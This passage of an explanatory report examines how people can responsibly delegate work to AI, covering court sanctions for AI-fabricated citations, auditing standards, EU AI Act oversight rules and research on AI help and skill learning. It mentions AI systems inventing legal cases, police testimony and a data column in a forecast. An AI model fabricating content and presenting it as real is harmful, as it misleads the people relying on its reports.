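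Anyone could have discovered that the cases didn't exist. But the Ninth Circuit's complaint about licensed attorneys suggests a stricter standard than the Fifth Circuit's abandoned rule, under which a check by any human would have been enough. The stricter standard makes sense for the faults in the last row of the table. For invented quotations, it matters more that someone looks them up than that the person has a licence.

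In both cases, the side that filed the false citations had won its appeal. The judges punished the failure to check and the lack of candour that followed, and didn't need to show that the errors had changed the result. The formula for delegation, by contrast, gives no weight to an error that does no harm. The difference is probably sensible, because a court can't recheck every citation in every brief and so depends on lawyers to check even the citations that turn out to be right.

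These cases are a poor guide to how often AI misleads lawyers. Elrod cites a database that had recorded 239 American cases of lawyers submitting AI fabrications by February 2026. A judge can show within minutes that a quotation is missing from an opinion, but can rarely show that a lawyer took a weak argument from an AI system without questioning it. Courts therefore mostly penalize the errors that take the least expertise to find. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes another such error, in which ChatGPT made up police testimony that anyone with the trial record could have checked.

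Opposing lawyers are also an unreliable safeguard against such errors, though they have every reason to look for them. In a fee dispute described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case. ABA Journal reports that another court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't told the court about the fabrications.

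### How auditors rely on work they can't do

Auditing has the most developed rules for relying on someone else's expertise. Suppose a company reports that it owes its future pensioners $80 million. The figure depends on how long people will live and what interest rates will be, and the auditor isn't an actuary. The auditor can engage one under *AS 1210*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. The standard defines a specialist as a person or firm, so an auditor can't cite it as permission to rely on AI. But its steps are a good guide to what relying on AI would require.

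First, the auditor assesses the actuary's competence from professional credentials, experience with this type of work and reputation. If the actuary's competence is insufficient, the auditor should not use the work. For an AI system, a benchmark score is a weak substitute for a licence, for reasons given earlier, but the auditor could get a fairly good equivalent of experience by giving the system old pension estimates that actuaries had already reviewed and checking how often it agreed with the actuaries. Without such a test, the auditor would have no adequate basis for using the system.

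To judge objectivity, the auditor next asks whether the actuary has financial, family or other ties to the company. If so, the auditor has to examine the data, assumptions and methods more closely or find another actuary. An AI system can lack independence in a way that this check for ties wasn't designed to find. If the company used the same AI model to produce its estimate, the estimate and the auditor's test may share errors, so an auditor using AI should also ask how the company arrived at its figure.

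The auditor and the actuary then agree, before the work starts, on who will test the data and who will evaluate the assumptions and the methods. The auditor also tells the actuary about anything in the company's situation that could affect the work. This step is easy to copy with an AI agent and would have helped the marketing manager. If she had asked the agent to list every column in the forecast, where it came from and what the agent had assumed, an accurate list would have shown that the agent had made up a column of cancellations. She could have spotted that without knowing any statistics.

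Finally, the auditor reads the actuary's report and compares it with the other evidence and their own knowledge of the company. The auditor doesn't have to redo the actuary's calculations. If the actuary assumed a workforce of 3,000 and the payroll lists 5,000 people, the auditor can see that something is wrong. If the manager's forecast labels 30 percent of customers as likely to cancel and only 8 percent cancelled last year, she should ask why. But the circular forecast could pass this check if the agent's made-up rule happened to label about 8 percent.

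How closely the auditor has to review the actuary's report depends on how much the auditor's conclusion rests on it, how likely a serious misstatement is, and how capable the actuary is. The auditor ordinarily has to do more work if the report contains disclaimers that affect its use, if the actuary lacks a reasonable basis for the data or important assumptions, or if the methods were not appropriate. Disclaimers are a less useful sign with chatbots, which attach much the same warning to good answers and bad ones. Inappropriate methods are the hardest sign for an outsider to recognise, and the standard doesn't remove that difficulty. The standard works partly because the actuary is also a professional with a licence and a reputation to lose. An AI system has neither, so whoever uses one in the actuary's place has to compensate by testing more or using a human specialist.

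### The EU's requirements for human overseers

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them at work. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and many older summaries are now out of date.

Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires them to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Lawmakers made the change partly to reduce the burden on small companies. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 27 July 2026.

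Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces a definition of AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. The definition doesn't include knowledge of the field in which someone uses AI. A literacy course might usefully teach the marketing manager that agents sometimes make up data, but not how to tell whether this agent had done so.

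The stronger requirements apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. *Article 14* mainly addresses providers, who must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

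Neither article is binding yet. The amendments postponed both to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

"Competence" could mean skill with the software or knowledge of the field. Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 concern the system, but it is hard to see how someone could correctly interpret a credit score, or know when to override one, without knowing something about lending. The loose wording lets the requirement fit very different jobs, but it also lets a company assign someone who knows only how to operate the software. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard too, since wrong suggestions still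 influenced the physicians described earlier despite their AI literacy training.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. As with a second AI system, the second person adds little if the same resemblance fools both people.

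### Blame without control

A company could meet all these requirements on paper by naming an overseer who can't really oversee anything. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

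One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane while trying to fly it by hand. They made serious mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors had failed. Much of the public discussion nevertheless focused on pilot error.

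An office version might be a company that gives one employee 200 AI-written contracts to approve every day and makes that person responsible for errors. An eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes per contract. The employee can't read them properly in that time, and refusing to approve them would hold up the whole department. When a bad clause gets through, the company can say that a human reviewer approved it.

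The lawyers in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* don't fit this description, because they could have opened the cases they cited. A Delaware case comes closer. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge fined the other two $3,000 and spared him. This is a reasonable compromise, because he could have refused to file a brief he hadn't had time to check, but he had less control over it than his colleagues did.

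The reply to Elish is that people check more carefully when they know they must answer for the result, and some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students do simulated flight tasks with an imperfect automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid too much. In an earlier study of professional pilots by some of the same researchers, holding pilots accountable made no clear difference, but those who felt more accountable checked the automation more often. Imposing accountability may add little for professionals because they already feel it.

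Elrod writes that the problem of fabricated citations is getting worse despite the penalties. This doesn't show that penalties fail, because lawyers now use AI more, and judges and opponents look harder for errors. Still, lawyers who know about the penalties and could easily avoid them keep incurring them.

Both sides of this argument seem right about different people. The threat of blame can make a lawyer open the cases, which is an effective check. But it can't help the marketing manager spot a circular forecast, however hard she looks, so it will either put her off using AI for forecasts or leave her to take the blame. It can even make checking worse if people face harder questions for overruling a correct AI than for accepting a wrong one. Penalties can also target the process. *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a judge in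 Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm to prevent such errors.

### Conditions the rules share

Legal ethics, auditing standards and the AI Act have different purposes but overlap on much of what makes delegation responsible. An identifiable person or organisation answers for the result, whether that is the lawyer who signs the brief, the partner in charge of the audit or the company that deploys the system. Whoever relies on the work has a reason to trust this helper with this kind of task and knows where the helper tends to fail. A competent person checks the work, more closely when more depends on it, and can reject it. The AI Act makes this power to reject explicit by requiring that the person have authority as well as competence.

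Some rules also require records. An auditor's specialist has to provide a report or equivalent documentation, and deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Courts don't require lawyers to document how they checked their citations, but when the lawyer in *Fletcher* couldn't describe any steps she had taken to verify her brief, the judges took this as a sign that she had taken none.

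The marketing manager's company could meet these conditions with fairly little effort. It would need to test the agent on a few past forecasts with known outcomes, have an analyst spend an hour on each important notebook, and let the analyst hold back the discounts until the forecast is sound. If the company instead asks the manager to tick a box confirming that she has reviewed the agent's work, it will be able to blame her for the error but will be no more likely to find it.

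## How routine work turns novices into specialists

Most specialists, including the analyst who could check the marketing manager's forecast, started on work that was routine for their field but new to them. If agents now do that work, what novices lose depends on what they would have learned from it.

### Three hundred contracts

Suppose a law firm's client wants to buy a company that makes kitchen equipment, and a junior lawyer called Nadia has to read the company's 300 supply contracts. She is looking for change-of-control clauses, which let a supplier end its contract if the company is sold. The work is dull, and law firms have usually given it to their least experienced people.

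At first, a novice reviewing supplier contracts follows a checklist and searches for the words "change of control". After thirty or forty contracts, she has noticed that many suppliers never use those words. Some forbid the company to "assign" the contract, and define assignment to include selling most of the company's shares. She learns to recognise this pattern, which her word search would have missed.

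She also learns what is normal. Nearly all the contracts let either side leave on one to three months' notice, so she stops when one requires eighteen, though her checklist doesn't mention notice periods. An analyst who finds 90 percent accuracy suspicious relies on the same kind of experience, since people need to see many ordinary cases before they can recognize an odd one. Reading many contracts also helps with rare problems. If 2 percent of contracts contain a certain trap, a junior who reads 30 of them has a 45 percent chance of seeing it at least once. One who reads 300 will almost certainly see it, and will see it six times on average.

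A novice learns nothing from a mistake she doesn't notice. Nadia stops reading a contract at the signatures and marks it as safe. A senior colleague sends it back because a two-page amendment, signed three years later, added the clause she was looking for. She will probably check for amendments for the rest of her career, but if nobody had corrected her, she would have learned that she could stop at the signatures.

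Nadia's final list has 23 contracts. The partner in charge worries about only two, because the company could replace the other 21 suppliers within weeks. Nadia hears this reasoning because she is in the meeting to answer questions about the list.

If an AI system had produced the list, Nadia might have read the 23 contracts on it to confirm that they belonged there. She would not have seen the other 277, which taught her what is normal. The missed amendment would have been the system's mistake, so the correction would have taught her less. She could still have gone to the meeting, but she might not have been invited.

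### What theories of skill predict

Nadia's progress fits the stages of skill that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described, which Rousse and Scapini use as their starting point. Novices apply explicit rules to features they can recognise without experience, such as the words "change of control". Advanced beginners pick up patterns from repeated exposure. Competent performers choose a plan that determines which details matter, and they start to care how it turns out. Proficient performers see at once what kind of situation they are in but still think about what to do. In familiar situations, experts mostly act without deliberating. A few reach mastery by experimenting until they extend what the field can do.

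On this account, people advance by being involved in real situations, and learning more rules can't replace that experience. If the simple work disappeared and nothing replaced it, novices would stay close to the checklist stage.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson valued routine work much less. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), he and two colleagues asked violinists at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone. By the age of 18, the best had practised for about 7,400 hours, and those training as music teachers for about 3,400. Ericsson attributed expertise to deliberate practice, meaning effortful exercises that target a specific weakness, with feedback and the chance to try again. He distinguished it from paid work, where people must produce results and so rely on methods they already trust. If he is right, most of Nadia's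 300 contracts taught her little, and she might have learned more from 50 chosen for their traps, with the answer given after each. A firm could then lose the routine work without harm, but only if it designed exercises to replace it.

The evidence for this is weakest in the professions. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Brooke Macnamara and colleagues pooled 88 studies. Deliberate practice accounted for 26 percent of the variation in performance in games, 21 percent in music and less than 1 percent in professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. He may well be right about the professions, since few lawyers do anything like a violinist's exercises. If so, the studies provide little evidence about whether such exercises could replace a junior's work.

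Fernand Gobet, another psychologist, explains expertise through the patterns people store in memory. His work builds on *Perception in Chess* (1973), in which William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in place, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered chunks, or familiar groups of pieces. Gobet and Simon later added templates, which are larger patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Nadia's template for a supply contract might have a slot for the notice period, with one to three months as the usual value.

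According to Rousse and Scapini, Gobet mainly objects that the Dreyfuses underestimate how much experts analyse and search through possibilities, which he thinks these stored patterns help them do. His account also suggests a different remedy. Novices would need many varied cases, but they might not need to do the work themselves. Nadia could build much the same templates by reading 300 contracts that an AI system had already reviewed, as long as she read them all carefully, including the ones marked safe.

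We can't tell from the old way of training lawyers which account is right, because that training combined real stakes, corrections and many cases. An employer replacing it has to either guess which of these mattered or keep all three.

### Learning at the edge of real work

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, a former teacher, argued that newcomers learn by doing small but genuine parts of a community's work and gradually taking on more. They focused on this process, which they called legitimate peripheral participation, more than on what goes on in a learner's head. The participation is legitimate because newcomers have an accepted place in the work, and peripheral because they do only part of it.

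Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* reproduces the book's account of tailors in West Africa, whose apprentices spent five years on average learning the trade. They learned the steps of making each garment in reverse order, starting with buttons and hems, then sewing, then cutting the cloth. They saw how the parts fit together by handling nearly finished trousers, and learned why the pieces were shaped as they were by sewing them. This order also kept beginners away from expensive mistakes, because they started with work they could redo, such as sewing on a button, and left cutting, which can't be undone, until last.

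The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship, where six people plot the ship's position together as it enters harbour. Newcomers start by measuring the depth or taking bearings on landmarks, then move through the six positions in the order that information passes between them, ending at the chart. The person at the chart has therefore done every job that feeds into it. Hutchins argued that this helps the team detect, diagnose and correct errors, presumably because someone who has taken many bearings knows how they go wrong. Someone who has only received bearings from a machine could plot them just as neatly but would be less able to tell which one might be wrong.

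Lave and Wenger acknowledged that apprenticeships can fail. Employers can use apprentices as cheap unskilled labour and keep them away from the skilled work. In one of their examples, trainee meat cutters in a supermarket worked at a wrapping machine, where they couldn't watch the experienced cutters. Although the trainees repeatedly did real work in the same building as the cutters, they mostly learned to wrap meat.

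Courses and simulators may be able to make up for some of the loss of junior jobs, because not all learning seems to be participation of this kind. An online guide to their work, *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, suggests that people may learn some things outside any particular setting, and quotes the education scholar Mark Tennant's complaint that Lave and Wenger were too eager to debunk formal education. The Navy's senior navigators said they preferred trainees who hadn't picked up bad habits at navigation school, but surgeons need to be taught anatomy before they operate.

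There is better evidence for the narrower claim that novices learn more when they work near specialists. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study that used office closures and a later return to the office to examine software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code. So novices could keep their routine tasks and still learn less if those tasks no longer brought them into contact with experienced colleagues.

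### Surgeons who no longer needed help

Robotic surgery comes close to a natural experiment on this question, because the robot took over the trainees' part of the job while the trainees stayed in the room. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs someone to help operate, usually a trainee surgeon, or resident. With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient and controls four mechanical arms alone.

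Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, spent two years investigating how this affected training. According to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), a repost of his IEEE Spectrum article, he watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals. He then interviewed surgeons at 13 other leading teaching hospitals and residents whom those surgeons considered average or high-performing.

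Residents learning robotic surgery got little practice. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to get more than 15 minutes at the controls in a four-hour operation. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes Beane's estimate that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". The practice they did get was also worse. In The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane explains that senior surgeons corrected residents constantly and in public, and often took back control. Once a senior surgeon takes over the robot, the resident can only watch, whereas a resident who makes a mistake in open surgery usually still has something to do.

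According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, Beane thought at most one in five residents at top institutions were succeeding. The rest still finished their training legally allowed to operate with the robot.

Those who succeeded relied on what Beane calls shadow learning, which went against the profession's norms and happened out of sight. Some specialised in robotics from medical school onwards and neglected their general training. That is risky because when a robotic operation goes badly wrong, the surgeon has to remove the robot, open the patient and fix the problem by hand.

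Others rehearsed in their spare time with videos and simulators. One resident watched an hour-long video of a procedure about 200 times. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening and wait for an empty operating room. Many public videos show operations where nothing went wrong, and some senior surgeons told Beane that the simulators included too few of the ways problems can compound. Residents could learn the controls and how a normal operation goes this way, but not much about recovering from their own errors.

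The remaining route was to operate with little supervision. Some residents worked under star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest parts. Others rotated into departments where the senior surgeons had less experience with the robot. Those surgeons were less able to notice lapses in the residents' work, and some asked the residents for advice. Residents thus learned the most where the checking was weakest, presumably at some risk to patients. Senior surgeons also gave more console time to residents who already operated well, which left less for the others.

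Beane's study explains convincingly how the robot made trainees optional, but its evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. He didn't test the residents' skill, and "ten to twenty times" is an estimate. *Operating in the shadows*, his thesis behind the study, says "only a very few" residents became confident and competent, possibly fewer than one in five.

### What the consoles recorded

The robots can record who is moving the instruments, so later researchers could measure what Beane had estimated. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) analysed 59 lung operations from 2022 and 2023 at a teaching hospital in Ohio. Of the time the instruments were in use, junior trainees controlled them for 2 percent and senior trainees for 23 percent. By this measure, senior trainees did at least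 half of the operation in only 6 of 42 cases. They did 42 percent of the easiest step but 14 percent of the most dangerous one, dissecting the pulmonary artery.

Operations in which trainees did more were not significantly longer or more expensive, though patients lost slightly more blood. This is mildly surprising, because concern about time and cost is a common reason for not letting trainees operate. But the study covered 59 operations of varying difficulty, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and surgeons may have handed over the controls mainly in easy cases.

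At a community hospital programme in the same state, residents did far more. For *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (2024), Yoder, Elson and colleagues collected reports on 66 operations from 2022. The typical resident controlled the robot for 51 to 75 percent of the operation but afterwards guessed 26 to 50 percent. Most of these residents were near the end of their training, and many of the operations were hernia repairs, which are much simpler than removing part of a lung. The few junior residents did no more than a quarter of the operation. Residents also chose which operations to report, so the true average may be lower.

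The hospital's equipment also affects how much practice trainees get. Some operating rooms have a second console, which lets the surgeon and trainee pass control back and forth. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* (Rahul, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies of this setup. In one comparison of 126 hysterectomies, trainees operated for a median of 54 minutes with a second console and 39 minutes without it, with no significant difference in complications. But a second console doesn't guarantee practice, because the lung trainees had one too.

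Robots also can't fully explain why trainees operate so little. Guo and colleagues cite data from US veterans' hospitals, where residents led only 3.7 percent of chest operations in 2004, before robots were common in chest surgery. By 2019 the figure was 0.5 percent. Guo and colleagues think robots contributed to the fall, but also suggest that surgeons may hand over less because hospitals now publish their results.

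### How much of the drudgery is necessary?

The surgical evidence doesn't quite support the defense senior specialists sometimes make of dull work, that it made them what they are. The residents had plenty of dull work, standing beside the patient and removing smoke and fluid while someone else operated.

Beane describes a similar case at an investment bank, from research by Callen Anthony. Junior analysts collected raw reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who worked out what a company was worth. The juniors did only the drudgery and missed the analysis that would have taught them valuation. In one group, juniors and partners ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work was slower, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were hard to catch. But they learned the whole process, and the group discovered that different software packages sometimes gave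 valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. The group might never have found this under the usual division of labour, so training the juniors also improved the checking.

In his main economic model, Ide assumes that every routine task is equally instructive, though he relaxes this assumption in an appendix. The bank and the supermarket show why the assumption matters. An employer could give the raw reports or the wrapping to a machine with little loss to anyone's education, provided that the juniors moved closer to the skilled work and didn't just leave.

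Specialists can also repeat the same work for years without learning anything from it. In *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (2005), Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues found 62 evaluations that compared doctors' performance with their age or years in practice. The more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome measured in 32 of the evaluations, and they did better on every outcome in only one. Older doctors' out-of-date training probably explains much of this, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that simply doing the job keeps making people better at it.

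Many fields have survived after earlier tools took over some of their routine steps. Rousse and Scapini mention computer-aided design, which replaced drawing on paper in architecture, and the databases that replaced law libraries. These examples count against the view that novices learn less whenever a tool takes over a routine task. But a field can survive even if its novices learn less, and Rousse and Scapini give no figures on what novices learned before and after these changes.

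The evidence on pocket calculators is much better. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, combined 79 research reports. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved, except in fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Aimee Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes* (2003) covered 54 studies and found no such harm. Hembree and Dessart looked at every grade, so the fourth-grade result may have been chance. But harm at that age is at least plausible, because children are still learning the arithmetic that the calculator does for them.

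The pupils still practised by hand in mathematics lessons, so the studies show only that a calculator does little harm when the practice continues. A law firm that gives its contracts to an AI system has no such lessons unless it sets them up, so the studies don't show that junior lawyers can do without contract review. Calculators are also almost never wrong, so a pupil only has to catch typing errors, which a rough estimate will usually reveal. Nadia would have to catch the amendment that the AI system missed, and she learned to look for amendments by reviewing contracts herself.

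## What AI help does to learning

Suppose Nadia's law firm lets half of its junior lawyers review contracts with an AI system, and a year later wants to know whether those lawyers have learned as much as the rest. The lists of clauses they hand in won't show this. If the system finds 90 percent of the change-of-control clauses and Nadia finds 80 percent of the ones it misses, her lists contain 98 percent of all the clauses. If she found only 40 percent of the ones it misses, her lists would still contain 94 percent. With a system that finds 99 percent, the same loss of skill would lower her total by less than half a percentage point.

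### Testing people without the AI

Psychologists distinguish performance (how well people do while they practise) from learning (what they can still do later and in other conditions). *Learning Versus Performance*, a 2015 review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork, shows that either can improve without the other. Practice that feels hard, such as recalling an answer instead of rereading it, often lowers scores at the time but raises them later. Psychologists call these helpful challenges "desirable difficulties". An AI system that removes them could raise people's practice scores but leave them having learned less.

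To find out how AI help affects learning, researchers have to randomly assign who may use AI while learning, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Then they take the AI away and test everyone, ideally after a delay and with some problems unlike the ones people practised on. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change they want to measure as *K*₁ − *K*₀, a person's unaided ability afterwards minus their unaided ability before. AI companies' records of millions of conversations don't include either measurement.

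Keeping a comparison group from using AI is hard. When Shen and Tamkin (2026) piloted the experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with online workers, 35 percent of those barred from AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and watched recordings of participants' screens.

### Developers and an unfamiliar library

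The main study had 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Then they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

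The AI users scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper describes this as 17 percent, though it is closer to 15. The difference is large either way, at 0.738 standard deviations, so a typical developer without AI did better than about three-quarters of those with it. The AI users didn't finish significantly sooner, although all of them completed both tasks and four of the 26 others ran out of time.

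The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz most like checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for the AI users. Some of the errors were instructive. For example, Trio code triggers a warning if the programmer forgets to wait for a function that runs in the background, and fixing that takes some understanding of how the library works. Nadia learned to look for amendments in much the same way. But the researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this part of the result is tentative.

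They also watched the recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| What the developer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or verify the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
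| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Took the AI's code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the developers without AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33 percent. This is weak evidence that asking for explanations helps, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already half understands Trio can ask a good question about it, while someone who is lost can only paste in the error message, so poor understanding may have caused the bad habits. The 37-point gap between the two sets of habits is also suspiciously large. Given how much the scores varied, ranking the AI users by quiz score and cutting the list in half would produce a gap of roughly 33 points. With only two to seven people in each row, some of the gap between habits is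 probably luck.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show what anyone remembered a week later. The assistant was a chatbot that people had to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, since they leave the user less to do. This is plausible, and inconvenient for Tamkin's employer, Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

### Practising with the answers available

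The largest of the experiments that found harm was in school mathematics. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students, some of whom practised with GPT-4 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Students with unrestricted access did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but then 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Another group used GPT-4 with instructions to give hints and withhold solutions. That group did 127 percent better on the practice problems, and Fan notes that its exam scores were not detectably worse.

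Students with unrestricted access wrongly thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with the hints overestimated how well they had done, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Juniors at a firm could easily make the same mistake if asked whether they were still learning.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

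That comparison was biased against the AI group. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5 and stay in the study. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it.

Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71 percent and the others 77 percent (0.20 standard deviations). The AI users still skipped slightly more problems, 10 percent against 7, but that difference could be chance. So the evidence that AI lowered performance on the next few problems is fairly good, but the evidence that it made people give up is weaker than the paper's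 title suggests. Participants were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had less reason to keep trying than a junior lawyer has.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people rather than from how they used the AI. People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the group that never had access. Neither of those groups had used AI, so AI can't explain the difference between them. The people who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions or more determined, and the three easy problems at the start were too coarse a test to reveal this.

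One way around this is to change how much people use AI without telling them how to use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem et al., 2026) did so by charging for help. Its 124 participants put six objects in order by following five logical rules. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, two groups could pay a small part of their bonus to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. One of these groups paid a lower price than the other, and a third group had no AI.

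All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, both without AI, people who never had AI gained 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This is the order we would expect if AI use displaces learning, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups is only weakly distinguishable from chance. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

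The study is more convincing on measurement. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's scores in the last phase from their scores in the middle one, they overestimated those who had asked the AI for help and underestimated those who hadn't. An employer who promoted people based on work done with AI would make the same mistake.

### Gains that remained without the AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that access to ChatGPT helped students learn. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student past about 11 percent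 of the class.

A week later, the students took a surprise second test. The AI group was still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, though a gap that size would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if AI made no difference. This result may still be more trustworthy than the first, because nobody broke the rules on the second test. During the first test, more students in the AI group had broken the rules, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

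The students had mostly used ChatGPT as a tutor. They spent the same total time as the others, but less of it writing and more reading and searching. Only 9 percent of the users, about six people, had it do the work for them. Their essays were far better than average on the day and slightly worse a week later.

The best evidence from a workplace also points to lasting gains. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 human customer-support agents at a software company. An AI system that suggested replies during customer chats raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15 percent, with the biggest gains among newer staff. During occasional outages, agents who had worked with the system for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions most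 closely seemed to have learned the most.

Outages make a good test because nobody can prepare for them, and these agents had used the AI for weeks or months. But there were few outages, and the researchers had to separate what the agents learned from the AI from what they would have learned on the job anyway. They also measured speed, and an agent who has absorbed many good replies will answer faster without necessarily being able to tell when a new one is wrong.

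### Reconciling the results

One possible explanation is that getting answers from AI harms learning and getting explanations helps it. Observing how people choose to use AI can't establish this, but researchers can test it by randomly steering people toward answers or explanations. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did so by giving learners the same AI tool with different instructions or settings. Steering learners toward explanations or their own effort raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no detectable difference in the other two.

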